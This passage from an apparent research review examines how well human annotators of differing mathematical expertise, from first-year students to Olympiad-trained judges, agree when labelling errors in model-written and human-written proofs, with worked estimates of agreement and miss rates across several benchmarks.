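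Many faulty solutions reached the correct final answer, which gives annotators no warning of an error. Among solutions with correct answers, annotators found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. In total, 521 solutions had errors that checking the final answer could not reveal. The agreement figures do not separate these solutions from those with wrong answers, so it is unclear whether doctoral annotators had as much trouble with the ones with correct answers as Uesato's labelers did.

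### Olympiad problems and the limits of a degree

Although the annotators did not have to solve any problems themselves, they told Zheng and colleagues that they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. This slowed them down and made their labels worse. The researchers noted that Olympiad-level problems can be hard even for doctoral students in mathematics. They gave annotators the reference solutions and answers, but told them to keep checking every step. The researchers do not report agreement without this help, so its effect is unknown.

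A reader can in principle check a step using only the problem and the steps before it, but written solutions skip details, and a surprising claim may be either a clever shortcut or a mistake. A reader who already knows a way to solve the problem can usually tell which it is, while other readers may have to prove or refute the claim from scratch.

A doctorate does not necessarily prepare people to check Olympiad solutions. Doctoral students spend years on the theory of one field, whereas an Olympiad problem usually needs only school-level knowledge and an unusual idea. A specialist in differential equations may not have looked for that kind of idea since school. The annotators' hesitation fits this explanation and suggests that familiarity with competition problems is a separate skill, which is one reason other projects recruit former Olympiad contestants as judges. However, the evidence is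 thin, since it consists of informal feedback and nobody gave the same solutions to contestants for comparison.

The fall in agreement on harder problems supports the same conclusion, although harder problems also had longer solutions. Faulty GSM8K solutions averaged 5.3 steps and faulty OlympiadBench solutions 8.9, so annotators had more steps to disagree about. Length doesn't explain the whole fall, because faulty Omni-MATH solutions were slightly shorter than those for OlympiadBench, at 8.6 steps, but the first three annotators agreed on fewer of them.

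Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, especially for Olympiad-level problems, and that the discarded solutions may have been too hard for the annotators. If they were, the published collection makes doctoral training look more adequate for this work than it was.

### Verdicts on easier problems

Agreement was higher in a project that asked for a verdict rather than the position of the first error. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had people check mathematical questions and answers that language models had written as possible training data. The "simple" items derive from GSM8K and the "challenging" ones from MATH. The 30 annotators were graduate students in science and engineering, so many may not have majored in mathematics, but they had completed core undergraduate mathematics courses and scored above a threshold on university entrance examinations.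 Another 10 people acted as reviewers.

The annotators solved each problem before judging it, and could use calculators and reference materials. If they judged an item wrong, they also chose a type of error. Two people labeled every item, and experts settled disagreements. Liang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but also works when different people label different items.

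| Judgement | Simple items | Challenging items |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a question is sound | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Question error: missing conditions | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Question error: unrealistic situation | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Question error: unclear wording | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Question error: contradictory conditions | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Answer error: logic | 0.80 | 0.78 |
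| Answer error: computation | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Answer error: expression | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The annotators' kappas of 0.87 on simple answers and 0.76 on challenging ones correspond to raw agreement of about 96% and 89%. This estimate assumes that they called answers wrong at the rates found in the final collection, where 163 of 800 simple answers and 447 of 1,200 challenging answers were wrong. At those rates, they would agree by chance on 68% of the simple answers and 53% of the challenging ones. If their mistakes were also independent, and they missed wrong answers as often as they flagged correct ones, each annotator was wrong on about 2% of simple answers and 6% of challenging ones.

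Much of the contrast with *ProcessBench* probably comes from the task, because two people who place the same error in different steps still agree that the answer is wrong. Liang and colleagues also removed some difficult cases, such as items with several independent errors that the annotators could not put in order.

The steepest fall is for computation errors, from 0.91 to 0.70, which is surprising because a wrong calculation sounds like the easiest mistake to recognise. The definitions may explain it. A mistake counts as a logic error if the first equation is wrong, and as a computation error if the equation is right but the working goes wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an answer starts from an equation that contradicts a stated condition and later evaluates 5 + 5 + 2 as 10. The annotator should record a logic error, because it came first. The two kinds are harder to tell apart in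 a long algebraic solution, so annotators may notice the same mistake but classify it differently. Liang and colleagues attribute the lowest kappas to ambiguous boundaries between categories.

The project also excluded all work by any annotator who matched the settled labels less than 90% of the time. The researchers do not report how many people this affected, or whether the kappas include the excluded labels. The rule makes the collection more reliable, but it also means the results describe annotators selected for agreeing with the consensus. It could exclude anyone who regularly caught errors that the others missed.

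### Long proofs with official solutions

Recent models make fewer mistakes on school-level problems, so newer projects have moved to proofs. *Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, divided into 1,860 steps. The paper describes its annotators as PhD-level experts, but according to its appendix, only 35 of the 52 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators worked through Turing, a company that supplies training data. They had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

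The researchers first labeled three solutions themselves and used them to revise the instructions with the annotators. Every solution then went through one round of grading and three of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average and reviewing took 63, which comes to 510 hours for 200 solutions. The stated total is over 500 hours, so the 63 minutes probably covers all three reviews, or about 21 minutes each. In that time, reviewers most likely checked the first person's labels rather than working through the whole proof again. Such reviews can correct many mistakes, but they provide less evidence than three independent labels would.

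The instructions settle some questions that well-trained people would otherwise answer differently. If a proof overlooks a case, no written step contains the mistake, so annotators mark the final step or the step that states the incomplete result. If a solution says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", annotators must check that the argument applies to that case. Every step that depends on an earlier error also counts as wrong. Clear rules like these probably raise agreement among annotators with any level of training.

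The annotators caught some subtle errors. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at a single point and then treated them as identical polynomials. A weaker automated checker accepted the step, but an annotator noted that equality at one point does not make the coefficients match.

The paper describes the reviews as agreement checks but gives no agreement figure. The only outside comparison is with AI systems. GPT-5, the best of those tested, agreed with the annotators on 94% of the steps they had called correct and 79% of those they had called incorrect. GPT-5 was surely wrong in many of the remaining cases, but nobody has reported how often the annotators were.

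### Graders matched to their own fields

A doctorate covers only a small part of mathematics, so one remedy is to give graders only problems from their own field. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) did this for 272 university-level problems in ten fields, from complex analysis to graph theory. Its 48 evaluators had or were studying for doctorates in mathematics or theoretical computer science, or had taken doctoral-level courses. They graded more than 1,300 proofs by five models, each grading only problems in areas where they had published.

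Evaluators gave each proof a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, explained the score, and marked where the errors were. The line between 0.75 and 0.9 matters most, because a proof passes at 0.9. A score of 0.9 allows for a small oversight, such as a missing explanation, while 0.75 means the proof has a minor error. Evaluators who agree about the mathematics could still disagree about whether a gap is a small oversight or a minor error.

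Two experts graded each problem "whenever possible", and a third resolved disagreements. The paper does not report how often two experts were available or how often they agreed. The work took over 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. If two people graded every proof, each spent less than 25 minutes on it, compared with 90 minutes for a first grading in *Hard2Verify*. University exercises may be quicker to check than Olympiad proofs, especially for a specialist.

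The project's main results, which compare AI judges with the experts, are hard to interpret without a figure for agreement between experts. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts' scores. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the AI judge, but some of it could come from disagreement between experts. If two experts' scores correlated at 0.7, for example, even a judge who always gave the average expert opinion would correlate at only about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) with a single expert. The adjudicated scores should be more reliable than a single expert's, but the paper doesn't include enough information to tell by how much.

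Some results suggest what specialists do differently. In complex analysis, two AI judges gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that specialists often accept unstated steps in standard integrals, while the AI judges penalise them. A human grader from another field might wrongly penalise them too. But the experts were sometimes strict. Their rubric allowed standard graduate-level theorems, yet they often took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the central part of the proof. Experts evidently apply their own standards even when they have a detailed rubric.

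Field knowledge can also reveal that the problem itself is faulty. One problem in the collection asks for a proof that the number of alternating permutations, in which the numbers go up and down in turn, equals the number of permutations with no descents, minus the number with one, plus the number with two, and so on. A descent is a place where the next number is smaller. For n = 2, one permutation has no descents and the other has one, so the sum is 0, although alternating permutations exist. The rubric therefore gives full marks only to solutions that treat even and odd n separately. A combinatorialist would probably know this at once. A grader who trusted the problem's wording could reward a proof of a false statement, though anyone who tried n = 2 would notice the error.

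### The human score in PRMBench

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a human score of 83.8 on its test of step labels, against 68.8 for the best AI system tested. The human score comes from three volunteers with a bachelor's degree or an equivalent qualification, not from experts. They labeled 450 solutions, 50 from each of nine categories, and each volunteer took three categories. It therefore appears that only one person labeled each solution, in which case agreement between annotators cannot be calculated.

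The score also combines two F1 scores, one for finding incorrect steps and one for recognising correct ones, so it is not the percentage of steps labeled correctly. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of a labeler's flags that are right. The researchers weighted the two scores to separate the tested models as much as possible. With equal weights and about 16% of steps wrong, as in the full collection, someone who caught 70% of the wrong steps and flagged 4.5% of the correct ones would score about 84, but would have labeled more than 91% of the steps correctly.

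Most of the errors are artificial. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert mistakes of a chosen type. Two of the nine categories consist of redundant or circular reasoning, which need not contain a false statement. The volunteers averaged 81.0 on these two, against 84.3 and 86.0 on the test's two other groups of categories. They scored highest, at 96.2, on the category of only correct solutions. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the collection and judged just over 92% of the inserted changes correct and reasonable, so the human labelers may have lost some points because of faulty gold labels.

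One published example shows how this could penalise a more knowledgeable labeler. The solution has to compute a product of cosines, and GPT-4o added a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines. The gold labels mark every step of the detour as incorrect, including the one that correctly states the formula, as well as a later step that correctly gives the product as 1/8. A mathematician who checked each statement for truth would accept both of these steps and lose points for doing so.

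## What competition-trained judges achieve

Several projects have recruited former Olympiad contestants to judge proofs because they know the kind of problem that made doctoral annotators hesitate. The best evidence comes from the 13 judges of *The Open Proof Corpus*, who agreed on about 90% of verdicts. Graders in other projects had looser ties to competitions, and their results are harder to interpret.

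### Thirteen judges and 5,062 proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues contacted each judge personally to check that they were qualified and motivated. Three of the most active judges had graded model-written proofs before. In four weeks the group judged 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, written by six models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level, and the rest came from undergraduate contests. The problems varied widely in difficulty. The best model solved 92% of those from the Irish Olympiad but only 18% of those from the shortlist of candidate problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

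Four experienced judges began with a pilot of about 300 proofs. About 35% of these went to two judges, a much larger share than in the main project. The researchers encouraged the judges to ask about even minor ambiguities, then revised the instructions. The final rule was to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 of the 7 points for an Olympiad problem. Judges could forgive a small slip in a calculation or a missing edge case if it was easy to repair. They had to reject a proof that skipped heavy algebra or called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious. An accepted proof can therefore contain an incorrect step, so these verdicts can't be converted directly into step labels.

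Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise for a proof or found it too convoluted, and could mark a verdict as uncertain. The option to abstain probably made the labels more accurate, since judges didn't have to guess about the proofs they understood least. The paper does not report how often judges abstained. Judges also saw the official solution if there was one and, for much of the project, machine-written notes on possible errors.

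The 13 judges worked quickly, giving about 430 verdicts each on average, counting second gradings. A judge working full time for all four weeks would have had about 22 minutes per proof, whereas the annotators for *Hard2Verify* spent 90 minutes on a first grading. Giving a verdict takes less time than labeling every step, and most problems came with about five proofs, so a judge could study a problem once and reuse that knowledge. The pace may still have caused some of the mistakes.

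### Overlooked errors

A tenth of the proofs received grades from two judges. The coordinator, an experienced judge and one of the paper's core authors, reviewed the disagreements. Most occurred because one judge had missed an error, an oversight that clearer instructions could not have prevented.

When judges disagree because one of them missed an error, the other can point it out. Such disagreements are therefore easier to resolve than the disputes over whether a step was justified that probably divided the doctoral annotators of *ProcessBench*. If judges miss errors independently, a second judge will also catch most of the errors the first one missed.

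A proof by DeepSeek's R1 model contains a mistake that is easy to overlook. The model has to show that a certain expression is at least 2. It correctly shows that the expression is at least 3 − S/3, where S is another sum, and that S is at least 3. It then concludes that the expression is at least 2. But 3 − S/3 gets smaller as S grows, so S being at least 3 shows only that 3 − S/3 is at most 2. Because both inequalities are true and the conclusion has the expected form, someone who checks each line separately without checking the inequality's direction could accept the proof.

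Judges rarely had a warning from the model that a proof was incorrect. The more than 1,700 incorrect proofs contained only 114 statements that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

Judges marked their verdicts as uncertain on less than 3% of proofs. If the share was similar among proofs with two judges, neither judge expressed doubt in at least two-thirds of the disagreements. This fits the coordinator's finding, because a judge who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to feel uncertain. It also means that rechecking only the uncertain verdicts would miss most of these mistakes.

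If a judge for the *Open Proof Corpus* often disagreed with the others, the coordinator went over the instructions with that judge. The paper does not describe removing judges or discarding their work, as Uesato's and Liang's teams did with labelers who fell short. Its agreement results are therefore more likely to reflect the whole group of judges.

### From 90.4% agreement to missed errors

The published error rate of 5% per judge rests on the assumptions that judges err independently and are as likely to accept a flawed proof as to reject a sound one. Dekoninck and colleagues give a margin of 2.6 percentage points for the 90.4% agreement between judges, which corresponds to an error rate between 3.6% and 6.5%. This range accounts only for chance variation in which proofs received two judges, not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

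One can drop the assumption that the two kinds of mistake are equally common. Let w be the share of proofs that are flawed, m the share of flawed proofs that a judge accepts, and f the share of sound proofs that a judge rejects. Two judges disagree about a flawed proof when exactly one of them misses the error, and about a sound proof when exactly one of them raises a false alarm. The rate of disagreement d is therefore

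d = 2w·m(1 − m) + 2(1 − w)·f(1 − f)

In the corpus, d is 0.096 and the judges labeled 57% of proofs as incorrect. If every mistake is a missed error, f is zero and m is about 0.093. The table compares this with other possibilities.

| Assumption about the judges' mistakes | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | All verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally likely | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
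| Missed errors cause three-quarters of disagreements | 6.8% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Missed errors only | 9.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
| False alarms only | 0% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

The total stays near 5% because exactly one judge is wrong in every disagreement, and the only other mistakes are the few that both judges make. The published estimate is therefore sound as an overall error rate if judges err independently. But it understates how often a judge misses an error, which matters most for catching flawed proofs. Since the coordinator traced most disagreements to missed errors, a miss rate of 7% to 9% is more plausible than 5%.

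The figure of 57% also needs a small correction, because it counts the proofs that judges rejected and leaves out any flawed proofs they accepted. If judges' only mistakes are missed errors, the rejected share is w(1 − m) = 0.57. Substituting this into the equation for d gives m = 0.096 / (2 × 0.57), or 8.4%, and w is then about 62%. So about 5% of all proofs would contain a disqualifying error but be labeled correct. Judges accepted only 43% of proofs, so this is about one in eight of the proofs they accepted. A model trained on the accepted proofs as examples of good reasoning would also be trained on these flawed ones.

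Errors in the human labels also limit their use for testing graders. A perfect grader would match only about 95% of the labels. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) concludes that the labels are too noisy to evaluate the strongest automated graders.

### Errors that both judges miss

All of these estimates still assume that the judges' mistakes are independent. Errors that no judge notices would raise the true miss rate without changing the estimate. If 57 proofs in 100 contain errors that a judge can catch and another 5 contain errors that no judge would notice, the true miss rate is 17% instead of 9%. With 10 such proofs instead of 5, it would be 23%.

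The coordinator's review covered only disagreements, so it can't show how many errors the judges shared. Some are likely because the judges had similar training and the same official solutions. An unusual proof may also be hard for everyone to follow, although judges who recognised the difficulty could abstain.

An experiment in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* comes closer to measuring how often experts miss the same errors. The researchers had a language model insert errors into correct solutions, with each set of errors meant to lower the mark by a certain number of points. Two experts then marked 50 of the resulting proofs, each out of 7. Their marks were never more than one point apart, but 17% of the human marks differed from the intended mark by two points or more. The model may have misjudged how serious its errors were, or both experts may have overlooked them. The published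 figures do not show which explanation is right, but they show that two experts can agree closely on a mark far from the intended one.

### Marks out of seven

The same study includes a smaller set of 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USAMO, the final round of the United States Olympiad. The researchers inserted the errors by hand. Two experts marked every solution, with the official solution and a marking scheme for reference. The paper calls them domain experts but does not say whether they had competed, so they may not belong in the same group as the judges of the *Open Proof Corpus*.

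Before discussing their marks, the experts gave the same mark to 28 of the 48 solutions (58%). Their marks differed by one point on 13 solutions, by two points on four and by more than two on three. They were therefore within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions and within two points on 94%.

The two experts' weighted kappa was 0.76, and the correlation between their marks was 0.89. This version of kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the difference between the marks, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. It equals the correlation when both graders have the same average and the same spread of marks. These experts' averages differed by only 0.08 points, so if the published figures are right, one expert's marks must have been much more spread out than the other's. They would then have ranked the solutions in much the same way but disagreed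 about how many points to deduct for a serious error.

The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so they knew where the errors were. Counting how many each expert caught would give a hit rate, but the published agreement figures only compare the experts with each other.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, obtained a similar result on errors that models made on their own. Five experts marked 435 proofs of problems from six competitions. All had experience at the level of a national Olympiad or the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. They first marked some proofs together to align their standards. Two or more experts then marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

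The experts used a marking scheme that a language model had written for each problem. They considered about 85% of these schemes reasonable and of high quality, and had instructions to give credit for valid approaches that a scheme did not cover. A shared scheme should raise agreement, because it fixes in advance how many points each part of the argument is worth. Low marks may also have raised agreement, because two experts who give 0 and 1 to a hopeless proof count as agreeing. The average mark was only 1.3 out of 7 on problems from the selection test for the US team.

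Agreement within one point can't be compared directly with the 90.4% for verdicts. Under the *Open Proof Corpus* rule, marks of 4 and 5 give opposite verdicts even though they differ by only one point, and marks of 0 and 3 give the same verdict.

### A group with mixed backgrounds

Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) recruited seven evaluators for *Brains vs. Bytes*. Each had won a national Olympiad medal or had a doctorate, completed or in progress, in a field such as mathematics or computer science. The results do not separate the medallists from the others, so it is unclear which background was more useful.

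The evaluators judged five models' solutions to 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. They called each solution correct, partially correct or incorrect, and classified the faulty reasoning in any that was not correct. Their team lead reviewed the work in parallel, mainly to make sure everyone applied the fault definitions consistently, and the group discussed borderline cases separately. This review could correct inconsistent labels, but the paper reports no agreement rate, so it is unclear how often labels needed correcting.

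A high rate would have meant little in any case, because someone who rejected every solution without reading it would have matched nearly all the labels. Averaged over the five models, the evaluators called about 95% of solutions incorrect, and no model had more than 4% of its solutions marked correct. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that the incorrect solutions typically contained blatant errors, so the evaluators probably had an easier task than the judges of the *Open Proof Corpus*. By the time of that project, o4-mini could solve almost 20% of the corpus's IMO shortlist problems. As models improve, more of their proofs are sound or nearly sound, and judges have to read more closely to tell the two apart.

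### Comparison with graduate-trained annotators

The judges of the *Open Proof Corpus* agreed on 90.4% of proofs, while pairs of doctoral annotators in *ProcessBench* agreed on at most 65% of the faulty solutions to Omni-MATH problems. This gap does not show that competition training is better than a doctorate, because the doctoral annotators had to name the first incorrect step, and that difference alone could explain it. If each competition-trained judge misses 9.3% of flawed proofs, both judges reject a flawed proof 82% of the time (0.907²). If they then named the same first error in three cases out of four, they would agree fully on only 62% of flawed proofs. Nobody has measured how often they would name the same error, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

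The science and engineering graduates of *MathDebugger* are a fairer comparison because they also gave verdicts. Their kappa for whether an answer was correct was 0.76 on items derived from the MATH collection. If each judge in the *Open Proof Corpus* rejected 57% of proofs, chance agreement was 51% and kappa was about 0.80. The judges therefore agreed about as well on Olympiad proofs as the graduates did on much easier problems, even though Liang's team had filtered its items and annotators. This is weak evidence for competition training, because the judges had help that the graduates lacked, such as official solutions.

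The solutions in *ProcessBench* also came from open models from 2024 or earlier, while those in the *Open Proof Corpus* came from stronger reasoning models from 2025. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Many proof problems have no final answer to reveal an error. For 112 problems that did have one, Dekoninck and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right answer. Uesato's labelers agreed least on solutions of this kind. The judges may have had the same difficulty, but their 90.4% covers the whole corpus, with no breakdown by type of problem.

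## Studies in which novices and experts judged the same arguments

As of December 2026, no known study has asked people with different levels of expertise to judge the same model-written steps. The clearest comparisons come from research on mathematics teaching, where novices and experts have judged the same human-written proofs. In one experiment, research mathematicians rejected every clearly flawed proof, while first-year students rejected about half. The gap between graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants who graded the same homework was much smaller.

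Some studies of model-written mathematics could have compared novices with experts but did not. The annotators for *Hard2Verify* included people with and without graduate degrees, but the paper treats them as one group. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), graduate students compared the approaches taken in pairs of model-written solutions. Their agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. The paper leaves the effect of annotators' mathematical backgrounds to future work.

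### Mathematicians and first-year students

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in the UK. The students had good school grades and had completed two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra. Each person read six short arguments alone at a screen, with no time limit, and judged each one valid or invalid.

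The first four arguments came from *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003). Undergraduates had written them as attempts to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. The fifth is a derivation of the integral of 1/x, and the sixth is an attempted proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1.

| Argument | Main weakness | Mathematicians who rejected it, of 12 | Students who rejected it, of 18 |
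|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many errors, and the conclusion does not follow | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | Unclear writing, but a valid proof according to the Seldens | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | No reason for the crucial step | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | Assumes that n is a multiple of 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | Relies on unstated definitions and properties | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | Uses a false claim about divisibility | 12 | 10 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected them in all 36 of their judgments, while the students did so in 26 of 54 (48%). The difference between the groups was statistically significant for each of these three arguments but for none of the others, on which the mathematicians disagreed with one another. Inglis and Alcock consider the validity of those other arguments debatable, so they did not score verdicts on them as right or wrong.

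The students could barely tell flawed arguments from sound ones. Seven of the 18 (39%) also rejected argument 2, which the Seldens regard as a valid proof, so a student's rejection was weak evidence of an error. The mathematicians rejected argument 2 about as often (42%), but at least one did so because of its presentation, saying that most of the ingredients for a proof were there but not in the right order. To get labels for logical errors alone, a project would have to tell its experts to ignore faults of presentation.

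The mathematicians' perfect score covers only three elementary arguments. Even if all 36 verdicts were independent, people with a true hit rate of 92% would get a perfect score about one time in 20. The judges of the *Open Proof Corpus*, who read longer and harder proofs, overlooked errors.

The students' results also don't show how well non-specialists would do if they were screened. Inglis and Alcock did not select students for their ability to find errors, whereas Uesato and colleagues rejected 70 of their 91 candidates. The 48% is an average, so a few students could have caught all three flawed arguments while others caught none. The published results don't include individual students' scores, so readers can't tell how many would have passed a screening test.

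Another difficulty in applying these results to model-written solutions is that Inglis and Alcock told participants that students had written the first four arguments and that the last two were journal submissions. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) found that mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate. Labelers might also change their standards if they know that a language model wrote a solution.

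### Where the two groups looked

Cameras hidden in the screen recorded where each person looked. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but students spent 55% of their time on formulas, while mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups looked at the formulas for about six minutes across the six arguments, and the mathematicians spent longer on the words.

The words contain most of the explicit logical connections, such as "suppose" and "therefore". Inglis and Alcock suggest that the students paid less attention to the logic. The formulas may also have been harder for the students to process. Each time their eyes stopped on a formula, they stayed for 433 milliseconds on average, compared with 343 for the mathematicians.

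The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, 79 times per argument compared with 53. Nearly all the extra movement was between consecutive lines. Inglis and Alcock interpret this extra movement as a search for *warrants*, the often unwritten reasons that let one step follow from those before it. A reader has to notice that a step needs a warrant, work out what it is, and decide whether it is sound.

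To test this interpretation, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of argument 6 went back from one line to the previous line and then returned. They classified six of the eight transitions between consecutive lines as needing a warrant. The other two did not need one because the later line only introduced a definition or an independent statement. On average, mathematicians made 14.9 more of these back-and-forth movements at the transitions that needed a warrant than at the others. For students, the difference was 5.0.

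This test has a weakness. Three times as many transitions needed a warrant as did not, so anyone who moved more between all lines would show a larger difference. But if the mathematicians had simply made 50% more movements everywhere, their difference would have been about 7.5, so the extra movement probably reflects some search for warrants. The students also looked back more where a warrant was needed, so they may have recognised that something was missing but put less effort into finding it.

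Eye movements show where people look but not what they conclude. The two groups also differ in knowledge, and a student who looks for the right warrant may still be unable to judge it. This analysis therefore can't establish that students would catch more errors if they looked back as often as mathematicians do.

Inglis and Alcock found no sign that mathematicians skim a proof for its structure before they check it line by line, though many believe they do. On average, half of a mathematician's reading time had passed before they first looked at the last line, compared with 66% for students. One mathematician told the researchers afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her recorded eye movements did not match this description.

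Weber and Mejía-Ramos disputed the finding in 2013, arguing that averages hide differences between readings and that an early look at the last line was a sign of skimming. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that a single early look can result from an accident, such as a head movement. One mathematician's eyes landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return to it until 51% had passed. From the complete recordings for argument 5, Inglis and Alcock concluded that nobody finished a first read-through in much less than 30% of their time.

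The arguments may have been too short to need skimming, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, repeated the test with research papers. Ten mathematicians each chose a paper they had been planning to read, between 4 and 53 pages long, and read it as if to write a short review. None of them looked at the last third of the paper during the first third of their reading time. In an earlier survey, 92% of mathematicians had agreed that it is not uncommon for them to skim a proof first. Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that mathematicians may mean something else by "skim" and might use it for an hour's reading.

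The ten mathematicians read to understand, whereas labelers read to check. This may not matter much, since Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in how people read under the two instructions. The skimming results are a reason for caution in writing labeling instructions, because experts may describe a method of checking that they do not follow themselves.

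### Students who discussed the arguments

Nine years before the Loughborough study appeared, Selden and Selden interviewed eight American undergraduates about the first four arguments. The students were studying mathematics or mathematics teaching and were a month into a course on writing proofs. Each first tried to prove the theorem, and two succeeded. All eight then read the arguments one at a time while thinking aloud, and afterwards went through all four again. The Seldens recorded a verdict at the start and end of each reading.

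| Argument | Correct at first | Unsure at first | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (many errors) | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 (valid) | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 3 (missing reason) | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 4 (assumes the conclusion) | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| All | 15 of 32 (47%) | 9 of 32 (28%) | 26 of 32 (81%) |

The Seldens describe the students' first verdicts as no better than chance. Some of the later improvement came from a change in the rules, since students could at first say they were unsure but had to decide at the end. If they had guessed in the nine cases where they were unsure, about 61% of their first verdicts would have been right, so the rule change accounts for roughly 40% of the improvement.

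The rest probably came from the interviews. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, asked questions and discussed how mathematicians write proofs, but never revealed whether an argument was valid. One student, KC, initially accepted argument 4. After several questions about its wording and whether she had finished, she noticed that the argument dealt with m when it should have dealt with n. She thought silently for half a minute, changed her verdict, and then traced m back to the unjustified assumption near the start.

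All eight students accepted the valid argument by the end, up from five at first, so the teacher's repeated questions had not simply made them suspicious of every argument. Such suspicion alone would have raised their scores, because three of the four arguments were flawed and a student who rejected all four would have been right 75% of the time. Extra time without useful questions may help less. One student spent 15 minutes on argument 1 before wrongly deciding that it was a proof with a minor error of notation.

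The students' final verdicts matched the Seldens' labels 81% of the time, compared with 79% for the Loughborough mathematicians judging the same four arguments. All the mathematicians' mismatches were on arguments 2 and 3, where they also disagreed with one another. On arguments 1 and 4, which contain clear mistakes, the mathematicians were always right and the interviewed students were right 12 times out of 16. The measured gap between novices and experts therefore depends heavily on whether the test includes debatable arguments and on who labels them.

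Eight mathematicians interviewed by Weber (2008) did better on the Seldens' arguments. According to Inglis and Alcock, all eight agreed on two of the arguments, and only three of their 16 verdicts on the other two went against the majority. All the groups were small, so the difference between the two groups of mathematicians could be due to chance.

Being able to prove the theorem seems to have helped the Seldens' students. The two who had proved it were the only ones to point out that argument 4 proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then n² is too. The doctoral annotators of *ProcessBench* similarly hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. But experience with a problem can also mislead. One of the two students had made a false start on her own proof and wrongly thought argument 1 contained the same misstep.

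Students also do somewhat better at reviewing one another's homework. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (van Bommel, 2018) summarises a study by Zerr and Zerr (2011) of 105 student reviews. The reviewers noticed that something was wrong in 62% of the 52 incorrect drafts, but dealt with all the problems in only 35%. Only two reviews of the 53 correct drafts suggested a change that would have introduced an error. The reviewers filled in a worksheet and received grades for their reviews, which may explain why they missed fewer flawed proofs than the Loughborough students did.

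### Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants

In the studies of mathematicians and first-year students, the two groups differed by many years of training. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared groups with a smaller difference in training: three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants from a proof-based computer science course. The assistants graded 30 student answers to a proof question with five connected parts, which was the hardest proof question on one assignment. One graduate and one undergraduate graded every answer independently.

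The pairs chose the same grade for solution quality on 130 of 150 parts (86.67%) and the same grade for writing quality 95.33% of the time. Most disagreements about solution quality were on two parts.

| Part of the question | Same grade for solution quality | Same grade for writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96.67% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 93.33% |
| C | 73.33% | 93.33% |
| D | 70.00% | 96.67% |
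| E | 93.33% | 93.33% |
| All | 86.67% | 95.33% |

Parts C and D account for 17 of the 20 disagreements about solution quality. Someone who looked only at the overall figure would miss how often the assistants differed on these parts. Mahinpei and colleagues do not report how common each grade was, so readers can't calculate kappa or tell how much of the agreement on the other parts is due to chance.

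Disagreements often arose because one assistant had missed an error, as they did among the judges of the *Open Proof Corpus*. The paper does not report whether undergraduate assistants missed more errors than graduate assistants, which would most directly measure the effect of the extra training. No two graduates graded the same answers, so the paper also cannot show whether the difference in training affected agreement. It had no effect if two graduates would also have agreed about 87% of the time.

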